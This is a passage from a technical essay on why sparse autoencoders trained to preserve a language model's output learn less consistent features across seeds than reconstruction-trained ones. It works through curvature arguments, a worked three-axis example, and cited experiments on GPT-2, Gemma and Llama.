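where 1(active) is 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise. G appears here only inside the single number dᵢᵀGdᵢ, which measures how much the decoder vector affects the output. If that number is small on every input, the whole encoder vector is sloppy. Otherwise, the activations x decide which of its components are stiff. A component of eᵢ is free if it is at right angles to every activation on which the feature is on.

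The same direction in activation space can therefore be sloppy for a decoder vector and stiff for an encoder vector. Suppose activations vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Adding this direction to dᵢ does not change the output, but adding it to eᵢ changes how strongly the feature activates, which changes the output through dᵢ.

A single token can also constrain more directions of the decoder vector than of the encoder vector. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, an essay on the flat regions of a network's training loss, explains that an input with a single output number removes at most one free dimension from the parameters. The same limit applies to an encoder vector, because each active token contributes a rank-one matrix xxᵀ to the curvature. If a feature in GPT-2 small is on for only 100 training tokens, the loss has no curvature along at least 668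 of the 768 dimensions of its encoder vector. For the decoder vector, each active token contributes a multiple of G, which may have hundreds of non-zero eigenvalues.

The formulas have three limits. First, they hold all other parameters fixed, so they overstate how well a vector is determined, just as varying one reaction rate at a time does in a model of a cell. Second, they ignore inputs on which the feature is off, although a large change in eᵢ may switch it on there and raise the loss. (In a TopK SAE, even a small change can abruptly replace one active feature with another.) Third, they include only the *Gauss–Newton* part of the Hessian, which needs no second derivatives of the model. No real SAE reproduces the output exactly, which would make the rest of the Hessian zero.

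### The same formulas under reconstruction loss

For a reconstruction loss of ½‖x − x̂‖², G is the identity matrix. A single decoder vector then has curvature E[zᵢ²] in every direction, so no component is sloppier than another. The whole vector can still be poorly determined if its feature is rarely active. If two features are equally strong when active, but one is active on one token in 10,000 and the other on one in 100, the rarer feature's decoder vector has a hundredth of the curvature and can move ten times as far for the same rise in loss.

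Mixtures of features can be sloppy too. Suppose two features have E[z₁²] = E[z₂²] = 1 and E[z₁z₂] = 0.99, so they are nearly always on together and in the same proportion. The matrix of these averages has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. Moving the two decoder vectors in opposite directions is therefore 199 times less stiff than moving them in the same direction, because opposite changes nearly cancel in the sum. If the features always occurred together in a fixed proportion, the loss would determine only one combination of d₁ and d₂. To prove that an SAE's features are nearly unique, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) accordingly requires that no two features always occur together.

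An output loss combines this problem with the unevenness of G. If G were the same on every input, each eigenvalue of the decoders' curvature would be the product of an eigenvalue of E[zᵢzⱼ] and an eigenvalue of G. If the eigenvalues of E[zᵢzⱼ] varied by a factor of 199 and those of G by a factor of 10,000, the curvature's eigenvalues would then vary by a factor of about two million.

Low curvature also slows training, since gradient descent takes small steps where the loss is nearly flat. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing each step by the Fisher matrix gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. Picozzi planted known directions in the activations of Pythia-410M and tried a correction of this kind, based on the matrix E[zᵢzⱼ]. The average cosine between planted and learned decoder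 vectors rose from 0.167 to 0.480. So at least some of the disagreement between reconstruction-trained SAEs may come from unfinished training rather than a lack of information in the activations.

### A three-axis example

Suppose activations have three entries, G = diag(1, 0.01, 0.0001) on every input, and a feature has E[z²] = 1. Its best decoder vector is (1, 0, 0), and training stops once the loss is within 0.005 of the minimum. Since the loss rises by ½λs², the largest displacement s that training tolerates along an axis with eigenvalue λ is √(0.01/λ):

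| Axis | Eigenvalue of G | Largest displacement | Cosine between runs displaced by + and − this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 | −0.98 |

Two runs displaced along the second axis end with the decoder vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). These are at right angles, so any matching rule based on cosine similarity would treat them as unrelated features, even though they have the same effect on the output to within the tolerance. Weighting the dot products by G, so that each axis counts according to its effect on the output, gives a cosine of 0.98. With a reconstruction loss and the same tolerance, no displacement could exceed 0.1, and the ordinary cosine between two such runs would also be at least 0.98.

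The runs could end in different places because gradient descent preserves much of the random initialisation along sloppy axes. With a constant step size, the error along each axis shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to that axis's eigenvalue. By the time the error along the second axis has fallen by 63 per cent, the error along the third has fallen by only 1 per cent. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter can weaken this effect.

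### What penalties and averaging add

The output loss does not fix a decoder vector's length, because the feature's strength can change to compensate. If a penalty applied to the strengths alone, training could keep lowering it by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the strengths. One remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length 1. Another, which Karvonen used, is to multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so that this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

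With decoder vectors of length 1, a penalty on the zᵢ is a penalty on the length of each vector zᵢdᵢ that the SAE adds. Among vectors with the same effect on the output, it therefore favours the shortest. In the three-axis example, (1, 1, 0) is 41 per cent longer than (1, 0, 0), so it costs more. If z is always 1 in the best solution and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, it adds a curvature of about 0.1 along the second and third axes. The largest displacements fall from 1 and 10 to about 0.3 each. (This ignores a slight shortening along the first axis.)

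Two such runs would agree well, but mostly because they share a penalty. The model's output would supply only about a tenth of the curvature along the second axis and almost none along the third. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* notes the same effect in networks' weights, where a regularisation term can reduce a continuous set of solutions to a point. A TopK SAE has no such penalty to bring its runs into agreement.

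Averaging over inputs adds constraints that do come from the model. G depends on the input, so a direction with no effect on one input may have an effect on another. If G is diag(1, 0) on half the inputs and diag(0, 1) on the rest, each matrix leaves one direction free, but their average leaves none. A direction stays free only if it has no effect on any input where the feature is on. If it has an effect on one such input in a thousand, its average curvature is small but not zero, so averaging often turns an exactly free direction into a sloppy one.

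Picozzi's experiments show that averaging G over too few contexts can make a change to activations more disruptive on other prompts. He designed changes using either G from the prompts on which he fitted the change or G averaged over a separate set of reference prompts. Changes designed with the first method disturbed the reference prompts' continuations at least twice as much.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) averages the Jacobian J over many prompts, keeps the directions with large singular values, and then trains an SAE on them. If a direction raises some quantity in half the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its effects cancel in this average, even though it matters in every context. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) avoids this by averaging JᵀJ over 8,000 events, because the contributions to that average cannot cancel. It also keeps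 a direction only if the direction reappears in separate data.

### Four reasons why two runs can differ

Some differences come from exact symmetries, which are changes that leave the output the same. Two examples are reordering the features and lengthening a feature's decoder vector while reducing its strength in proportion. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) adds splitting one feature into several. In SAEs that allow negative strengths, flipping the signs of a feature's vectors and its strength also leaves the output the same. Good matching removes differences in order, length and sign, but one-to-one matching cannot undo a split.

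Other differences lie in an exact null space, where the curvature is zero even though no symmetry connects the solutions. For example, GPT-2's final normalisation step removes the mean of the activation's entries and its overall scale, so small changes to these two quantities just before that step do not affect the output. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the normalisation steps in earlier layers need not add more null directions, because each block adds its result to its input and so passes on whatever its normalisation step removes.

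The output constrains near-flat directions, such as the second and third axes in the example, so weakly that training can stop far from the best value. Strictly, only these directions are sloppy, although *The Degeneracy Distillery* (Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) defines "degeneracy" to include exact null spaces too. More precise training on the same inputs narrows the range of values along a near-flat direction but not along a null one.

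Finally, two runs can reach separate minima. Suppose an SAE with a single feature and no constant vector reconstructs activations, half of which are (1, 0) and half (0, 1). Without a penalty, every direction between the two is equally good. A small sparsity penalty makes the intermediate directions worse and leaves two equally good minima, one at each end. Their decoder vectors are at right angles, yet each is well determined locally. The curvature at one minimum can't be used to detect the other, and neither longer training nor more data of the same kind would favor either one.

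Encoders can also differ when the dictionary is fixed. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. The proof allows encoders of any complexity, so an ordinary SAE's one-layer encoder may be unable to compute the alternative.

### How uneven the output metric is

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly in GPT-2 small, for 100 contexts at each of four layers. They summarised its eigenvalues by an effective rank, which would be 768 if all the eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were nonzero.

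| Layer | Condition number (largest eigenvalue ÷ smallest) | Effective rank, out of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 million | 18 |
| 6 | 71 million | 29 |
| 9 | 50 million | 117 |
| 11 | 49 million | 131 |

A ratio of 50 million means that an activation can move about 7,000 times as far along the sloppiest direction as along the stiffest for the same predicted change in output. The unevenness is greatest in early layers, where more of the model lies between the activation and the output. These figures are medians over single contexts. The curvature of a decoder vector averages G over many contexts, so it is probably less uneven.

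It is also unclear whether G's eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as a sloppy model's are. Picozzi found that at the output end of many models, the eigenvalues fall roughly as one over their rank between ranks 2 and 80, so the 80th is only about forty times smaller than the second. In a sum of exponentials, each eigenvalue is instead smaller than the previous one by a roughly constant factor.

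The objection about units also applies here. Picozzi points out that one can rewrite a hidden layer in any other linear coordinates and compensate in the later layers without changing any prediction. This changes the eigenvalues of G but not the predicted effect of any actual change in the activation. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors also depends on the coordinates, so the eigenvalues in the model's original coordinates are the relevant ones for explaining low cosines between two runs in those coordinates.

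All of these are spectra of G. Nobody appears to have published the eigenvalue spectrum of an SAE's own parameters, so the claim that output-trained SAEs are sloppy rests on the derivation, the measurements of G and comparisons between seeds. An SAE with 16,000 features on GPT-2 small has about 25 million parameters, too many to write out the full Hessian. Results from much smaller models may indicate what its spectrum would look like. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the complete spectra of five trained recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters each. The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine powers of ten, with no gap between stiff and flat directions, so the number of "flat" directions depended on the chosen cutoff.

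### Pushing activations further

The output metric describes small changes, but two SAEs may differ by large ones. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prompt Geometry* that a direction with no effect at one point may have one further along a path. To test larger changes, researchers add a vector to an activation, increase its length while keeping its direction fixed, and record how the output changes.

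Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, did this just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on about two million tokens. Two activations there are about 82 apart on average. Heimersheim and a colleague had earlier found that pushing activations towards other real activations had a larger effect than pushing them towards random vectors with the same mean and covariance. This suggested that the model responds especially to the directions of real features.

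The comparison was flawed because a push from one activation towards another partly subtracts the original activation, and pushes that included this subtraction changed the output more. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations as a baseline, taking either two real ones or two random vectors with matching mean and covariance. These two baselines had almost the same effect, so the apparent advantage of real activations largely disappeared. Both still changed the output more than completely random directions did, as expected if G is uneven and its stiff directions overlap with those along which activations vary.

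The new baseline also partly explains why replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the output far more than a completely random change of the same length does. At layer 6, the reconstruction error changed the output about as much as the new baseline did, although results varied at other layers.

Lee and Heimersheim then pushed activations along the decoder vectors of different SAEs. At similar sparsity, vectors from the purely end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect on the output, even though end-to-end SAEs train on output loss without reconstructing the activation at their own layer. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these vectors are spread more evenly over all directions. A compatible explanation, based on the curvature formula, is that the vectors have large sloppy components, which add length but little effect. In the three-axis example, scaling (1, 1, 0) to length 1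 halves its predicted effect on the output. The experiment is weak evidence about what these vectors do in normal use, because it used features that were off in the given context, and training constrains a decoder vector only where its feature is on.

The curves of divergence against length typically began with a plateau and then rose more steeply. *Activation plateaus* traces the plateaus to the model's MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. Holding these blocks' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention blocks' outputs fixed did not. Real activations seem to differ from arbitrary sums of SAE features in this respect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from these features lacked the plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry resembled those of real activations.

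Plateaus, which are particularly clear for end-to-end SAEs, limit how far one can trust the quadratic formula. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these SAEs' reconstruction errors, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, well over half the typical distance between two activations, and then rose sharply. The errors therefore lie along directions that are nearly flat over a long but limited distance. A displacement of 10 along the third axis of the example may be possible in a real model, but the curvature at the minimum does not guarantee it.

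## Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the output

One way to test this analysis is to train similar SAEs on different losses and compare them, as Braun and colleagues did with GPT-2 small in 2024. The model is tiny by current standards, but their experiment remains the main evidence on whether such SAEs contain the same features, because later work has mostly tried to make output-trained SAEs more accurate or reduce the compute they need.

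### Three losses

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 features, 60 for every entry of the activation, and saw about 410 million tokens of web text. The language model's own weights stayed fixed, and every decoder vector had length 1. The SAEs differed in their loss:

local: ‖x − x̂‖² + φ Σ zᵢ

end-to-end: KL + φ Σ zᵢ

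end-to-end with downstream terms: KL + φ Σ zᵢ + (β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here φ is the strength of the sparsity penalty, and KL is the divergence between the model's original output and its output when x̂ replaces x. In the last formula, l is the SAE's layer and L is the number of layers. The sum runs over the layers k after the SAE, where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation with the SAE inserted. β is the weight on these *downstream terms*. Neither end-to-end loss compares x̂ with x at the SAE's own layer.

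The downstream terms penalize changes to later activations. An SAE trained only on the output could exploit a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else, so that the model reaches the right predictions by an unusual route. Different routes usually pass through different activations, so the penalty discourages this.

Braun and colleagues closely compared one layer-6 SAE of each type, choosing two with similar effects on the model's cross-entropy loss. This loss measures the model's accuracy as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

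| | Local | End-to-end | With downstream terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Features in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Rise in cross-entropy loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Length of x̂ relative to x, after the first token | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

A rise of 0.145 in cross-entropy loss multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.87. For the same damage to the predictions, the end-to-end SAE needs only 40 per cent as many active features as the local one. The ranking is the same at layers 2 and 10. This supports the argument that an SAE trained to reconstruct activations uses some of its features for variation that the predictions don't need.

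Although the end-to-end SAE's predictions were about as good as the local SAE's, its activations were much further from the original activations at every later layer. Adding the downstream terms removed most of this difference, and in the last layers the errors were almost the same as the local SAE's.

The last row of the table shows one way an activation can change without much effect on the output. A normalisation step rescales the activation before each block of GPT-2 reads it, so the block receives nearly the same input if the whole activation shrinks. The output loss therefore does little to prevent shrinking, while smaller strengths zᵢ reduce the sparsity penalty. The end-to-end reconstructions shrank to 31 per cent of the original length at layer 6 and to 15 per cent at layer 10. Shrinking still has some effect on the output, since later blocks add results of normal size to an activation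 that is now too short. Few blocks remain after layer 10, which may be why the SAE shrinks activations most there.

Shrinkage accounts for only part of the error. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much better, but they ranked about the same relative to the local SAE. Their reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions.

### The same loss with different features

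Braun and colleagues then trained each type of SAE again with another seed. For every decoder vector in one SAE, they found the most similar decoder vector in the other. The two local SAEs had similar features, as did the two SAEs with downstream terms, but the two end-to-end SAEs had quite different features. Yet for all three types, across a range of layers and penalties, changing the seed barely affected the loss or the number of active features.

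The curvature formulas predict this pattern of stable predictions and unstable decoder vectors for an output loss. The matching rule is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because it allowed several features to share one partner, which can only make two dictionaries look more alike. The end-to-end runs disagreed even though their loss included a sparsity penalty.

Within a single SAE, the end-to-end decoder vectors were also less similar to one another. The average cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower than in the local SAE. Braun and colleagues read this as a sign of less *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar directions. Large sloppy components would also lower the cosine. Two decoder vectors that share a stiff component have a low cosine if each also has a long component in an arbitrary direction,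 whether they belong to the same SAE or to different runs. Both explanations are probably partly right.

### Whether the encoders agree

In the online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the encoder might turn each feature on for the same inputs in every run, even though decoder directions should be expected to vary because many changes to an activation have no effect on the output. If so, researchers could still use an end-to-end SAE to find which inputs matter to the output, even if they could not rely on its decoder vectors. One of the paper's authors replied that he did not find this intuitive.

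The conjecture was reasonable because a decoder vector can move far along a sloppy direction of G without changing when its feature is on.

The reader later obtained the SAEs for both seeds and compared their encoder vectors. He also compared the sets of tokens on which features were on, using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of tokens on which both features are on divided by the number on which at least one is. For example, two features that are each on for 100 tokens and share 60 of them have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. The end-to-end SAEs had a much lower Jaccard similarity across seeds than the other types. He concluded that the paper was right that end-to-end SAEs learn quite different features with each seed. The check was informal, and he excluded features that were on for fewer than ten tokens.

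Comparing tokens is more informative than comparing encoder vectors. Two encoder vectors can have a low cosine because they differ in directions that never occur in the activations, even though the features are on for the same inputs. Such differences don't affect the Jaccard similarity. If it is low, a person who labels features by reading the texts that activate them would get a different set of labels after each run. This is a more serious problem than unstable decoder vectors, since most feature labels come from such texts.

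### Near-flat directions or separate minima

The explanation for this result has to involve several features at once, because moving an individual decoder vector along its near-flat directions changes no feature's activations.

Suppose four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, all require the same change in the output. In one run, feature 1 is on for A and B and feature 2 for C and D. In another run, feature 1 is on for A and C and feature 2 for B and D. If both features have the same effect on the output, the two runs have the same KL divergence, number of active features and sparsity penalty. But any feature from one run has a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3 with any feature from the other.

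A reconstruction loss can differ between these runs. Suppose the activations for A and B share a component that those for C and D lack. A feature for A and B can include this component in its decoder vector, but a feature for A and C cannot include it without adding an error to the reconstruction of C. The output loss does not depend on this component if the later layers don't use it.

Whether the two solutions lie in one flat valley or in separate minima depends on the penalty and the encoder. On B, one could gradually lower the strength of feature 1 and raise that of feature 2 by the same amount, and do the reverse on C. The sum of the strengths would stay constant, so neither the output nor the penalty would change along the way. The previous section's formulas miss this freedom because they change one vector at a time. For two encoder vectors, the curvature also contains the cross term

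E[1(both active) · (dᵢᵀGdⱼ) · xxᵀ]

If dᵢ and dⱼ have the same effect on the output, opposite changes in the two encoder vectors cancel wherever both features are on.

But a one-layer encoder may be unable to make such a gradual exchange. A limit on the number of active features, as in a TopK SAE, would also prevent it, because halfway through, both features are active instead of one. In either case, the two solutions are separate minima, and no amount of further training would make the runs converge to the same solution.

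Some evidence suggests that slow training along near-flat directions also contributes. When Braun and colleagues doubled the training data from 400,000 to 800,000 text samples, the local SAEs hardly improved, but the end-to-end SAEs kept improving and used fewer features. In a later comparison on larger models, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) report in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* that their end-to-end SAEs may not have converged after more than a week of training. The weak effect that Lee and Heimersheim measured for end-to-end decoder vectors also fits this account.

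Most likely, sloppy components make the decoder vectors differ, and the freedom to divide the inputs differently among features makes the activations differ. To test whether two SAEs lie in the same valley or in separate minima, one could match their features and measure the loss along a path between them. If the loss stays low, they lie in the same valley. If it rises along a straight path, that is weaker evidence for separate minima, because a curved path might avoid the rise. Neither the paper nor the reader's follow-up includes such a test.

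### How downstream terms stiffen the sloppy directions

Let Jₖ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation at layer k with respect to the activation at the SAE's layer. If the SAE changes its output by a small vector δ, the later activation changes by about Jₖδ. The downstream term for that layer is then ‖Jₖδ‖² = δᵀJₖᵀJₖδ. Adding these terms to ½δᵀGδ gives

½ δᵀ(G + w Σₖ JₖᵀJₖ)δ, with w = 2β/(L − l)

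The sum in brackets replaces G in the curvature formulas for the encoder and decoder vectors. Each JₖᵀJₖ has no negative eigenvalues, so the added terms can only make directions stiffer or leave them unchanged.

The downstream terms add the most, relative to the output metric G, in directions where G is weakest. Each block adds its result to its input, so a direction v that no later block responds to reaches every later layer unchanged, and Jₖv = v. Each downstream term then penalises an error along v exactly as a reconstruction loss at the SAE's own layer would. A direction stays sloppy only if later blocks cancel it, and even then the terms at layers before the cancellation penalise errors along it.

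In the earlier three-axis example, G was diag(1, 0.01, 0.0001). Suppose the activation reaches the later layers unchanged and the downstream terms together add 0.1 along every axis. The eigenvalues become 1.1, 0.11 and 0.1001. With the same tolerance in the loss, the largest displacement falls from 1 to 0.30 along the second axis and from 10 to 0.32 along the third. The cosine between two runs displaced by these amounts in opposite directions rises from 0 to 0.83 for the second axis and from −0.98 to 0.82 for the third.

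A sparsity penalty of suitable strength can produce similar numbers, but it shrinks any component the output does not need. The downstream terms instead favour the component that the model's own activation has. They also determine the choice in the example of the four kinds of text, provided the component shared by A and B reaches the later layers.

### What the remedy costs

The disadvantage follows from the same formula. Researchers train on output loss so that the SAE can ignore what the model doesn't use, but the residual stream carries unused directions to later layers, where they enter the downstream terms. Braun and colleagues warned that these terms may encourage features that matter less to the output.

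The size of β therefore matters. They set it to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, but to only 0.05 at layer 10. At layer 10, they also found that the direction of greatest variation hardly affects the output after the first token. The SAE with downstream terms mostly dropped this direction at those later tokens, where the correlation between its input and output along the direction was only 0.26. At the first token, where activations are unusually large, the correlation was 0.996. With β fifty times higher, as at the other two layers, the SAE might well have kept the direction at every token.

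Adding the downstream terms seems to require few extra active features. At layer 6, the SAE with these terms used 36.8 features per token, compared with 27.5 for the purely end-to-end SAE, but it also damaged the predictions less. Over the whole range of penalties, the two types performed about equally well. The SAE with downstream terms also had fewer features in use overall, whereas one would expect more if the terms brought back many unnecessary features. This count is hard to interpret, though. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate lowers it for every type of SAE, and at layer 6 the gradients in the run with downstream terms were more than five times as large as in the purely end-to-end run. At layer 10, where the gradients were smaller, both SAEs used about 25,000 features.

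Individual features suggest that the downstream terms do not simply restore the local SAE. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". In the same region, the SAE with downstream terms had features that were active for "by" or "from" in many contexts, but it had many more features for the marker that separates documents. Automatic scoring rated the features of the SAE with downstream terms at least as easy to describe as the local SAE's.

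The agreement between seeds is evidence that the model's later activations and its output together determine the features fairly well, but not that the output alone does. Preserving both may be the better criterion for a researcher who wants to know how the model computes its predictions, because the later activations are part of that computation. The agreement is less informative for someone who wants only the features that the output requires, because it comes partly from the constraint on later activations.

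### Fine-tuning an ordinary SAE

A cheaper remedy is to start from a finished SAE that already reconstructs activations well. Karvonen's brief fine-tune at the end of training uses this loss:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

He reset α for every batch so that the squared error and the KL term were equally large. The squared error gives every direction the same minimum curvature, so no direction is sloppy because of G alone. The KL term adds more curvature along directions that affect the output.

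Karvonen also tried fine-tuning with the KL term alone. The model's loss on new text was virtually the same as with the mixture, but the reconstruction error was significantly worse. The SAE's reconstructions had moved away from the original activations with almost no effect on the predictions. This shows, without comparing seeds, that the output loss does not fully determine the reconstructions.

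The useful part of the correction seems to be simple, since fine-tuning still achieved more than half of the full improvement when Karvonen restricted the changes in the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2. A rank-2 change to the decoder matrix can shift the decoder vectors only along directions in a single plane. This result is consistent with the output depending mainly on a few stiff directions, but does not prove that it does. In three of the four SAEs whose weights he tracked, the decoder vectors turned further than the encoder vectors during fine-tuning. The encoder vectors turned further in the fourth, a ReLU SAE with 16,000 features.

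Training hardly moves a vector along sloppy directions, so a short fine-tune should leave most of the original features recognisable and any disagreement between the original SAEs in place. Karvonen did not compare seeds, so the results do not test this.

Karvonen compared the fine-tuned SAEs with others trained on the mixed loss from the beginning. He calls the latter "end-to-end", but they keep the reconstruction loss at their own layer. The cross-entropy loss was similar, but the SAEs trained on the mixed loss throughout did notably worse on several tests of their features. One of these tests measures whether a researcher can change one attribute of a city in the model, such as its location, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Karvonen suggests that the two kinds of SAE may have found fundamentally different features. He says the cause could also be that training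 on output loss has to process whole texts in order, which makes the activations in each batch more alike. In a separate fine-tuning test, however, a batch sixteen times as large made little difference.

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an SAE that reads each token's activation at whichever layer most influences the prediction. They froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, which reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98 on their scale. Because the encoder did not change, an interpreter looking only at the texts that activate each feature would see no difference between the SAE before and after fine-tuning, although its effect on the output changed greatly.

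The same experiment shows a weakness of cross-entropy as a measure of whether an SAE preserves the output. Before the fine-tuning, inserting the SAE improved the model's next-token prediction, lowering the cross-entropy loss by 0.20. After it, the loss was 0.07 higher than the original model's, even though the output was much closer to the original. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so two SAEs with the same cross-entropy loss, such as those in the layer-6 comparison, may still change the rest of the distribution differently.

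### Adapting the model to its SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark reversed the procedure. They froze a finished SAE and adjusted the language model around it with *low-rank adaptation*, which adds a small correction to each weight matrix:

W₀x becomes W₀x + ABx

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays fixed. A and B are much narrower matrices, so their product has low rank and they take little compute to train. The training loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

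Training adapters on the layers after the SAE for 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55 per cent of the extra cross-entropy loss that the SAEs caused in Google's Gemma-2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, this method reached a given loss 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 2 to 10 times faster, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88 per cent of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, another sign that much of the SAE's error is easy to correct.

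Chen and colleagues also checked whether the adapted model computes its output in an unusual way, a concern Braun and colleagues had raised about end-to-end SAEs. They found instead that the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapter than without it.

This method adds no new uncertainty to the SAE's encoder and decoder vectors, because it does not change them. If the adapters come only after the SAE, each feature is still active on exactly the same inputs. For TopK SAEs, however, Chen and colleagues also adapted earlier layers, which can change the activations that the SAE receives. The adapters do change the effect of each decoder vector, because the later layers respond to it differently. For example, adding a feature related to Donald Trump to the activations raised the likelihood of matching texts more in the adapted model than in the original.

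The remaining freedom is in the adapter. Multiplying A by any invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves AB unchanged, and different products may also reduce the KL divergence equally well. This does no harm if nobody interprets the adapter. But the adapted model differs slightly from the original, so a researcher who measures what a feature does in the adapted model has to repeat the measurement in the original before drawing conclusions about the original.

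### Output losses in newer tools

Researchers continue to train tools on output loss. For example, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses SAEs trained only on KL divergence as baselines.

*Transcoders*, which are related to SAEs, imitate what a block of the model computes instead of copying an activation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with transcoders trained end to end and found the transcoders less robust when the evaluation differed from the training. An output loss constrains a tool only when the tool is inserted into the model as it was during training.

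A small activation error does not guarantee that a tool preserves the model's output. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a "bridging" loss to training, which helps the tools' outputs work with the model's later computation. Without this loss, the activation error stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose when the tools replaced parts of the model, especially the final layers.

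It is still unclear how much of the disagreement between end-to-end SAEs would disappear with more training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question for SAEs that are not end-to-end, comparing SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the predictions nearly as well as the reference.

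Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the encoder and decoder directions of two such SAEs converge as the data grow, under several conditions, one of which is that all the solutions with the lowest possible loss contain the same features. An output loss violates this condition if some directions can change without changing the loss at all, or if there are several equally good ways to divide the inputs among features. Repeating their experiment with end-to-end SAEs would help to distinguish the explanations. If slow training causes the disagreement, agreement should keep rising with more data and training, but if the loss has many equally good solutions, agreement should level off well below a complete match.

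## Sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations, as a comparison

SAEs trained on reconstruction loss should agree between seeds if the output loss is the only reason that end-to-end SAEs differ. They did agree in Braun and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, but they agreed much less in later experiments with other models and other ways of enforcing sparsity.

### Agreement depends on the sparsity rule

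Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama-3-8B, changing only the random seed. Under a strict rule that requires both the encoder and the decoder to match, two runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. They also trained nine SAEs on the smaller Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of the features in a run had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

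Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of the feature predicted its activations with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The matching paired it with a feature in the other run that responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10.

Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that enforce sparsity with a penalty on the strengths zᵢ agreed better than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features. Ghosh and colleagues found the same ranking on Gemma-2-2B. After 50 million tokens, 47 per cent of features in an SAE with a penalty had a strict match in the reference SAE, compared with 29 per cent for a variant of TopK.

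Braun and colleagues used a penalty too, which probably explains why their reconstruction-trained SAEs were similar across seeds. SAEs can differ across seeds without an output loss, but the output loss still made a difference in their experiment, because all their SAEs had the same kind of penalty and only the purely end-to-end ones differed.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two runs show only whether a feature recurred once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they then estimated a *reappearance probability*:

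pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector whose cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The average probability was 0.75.

The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44 per cent. This fits the curvature formula, in which a rarely active feature has a poorly determined decoder vector. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mention a string of letters, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Descriptions of stable features more often mention a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy, on a test set of 100.

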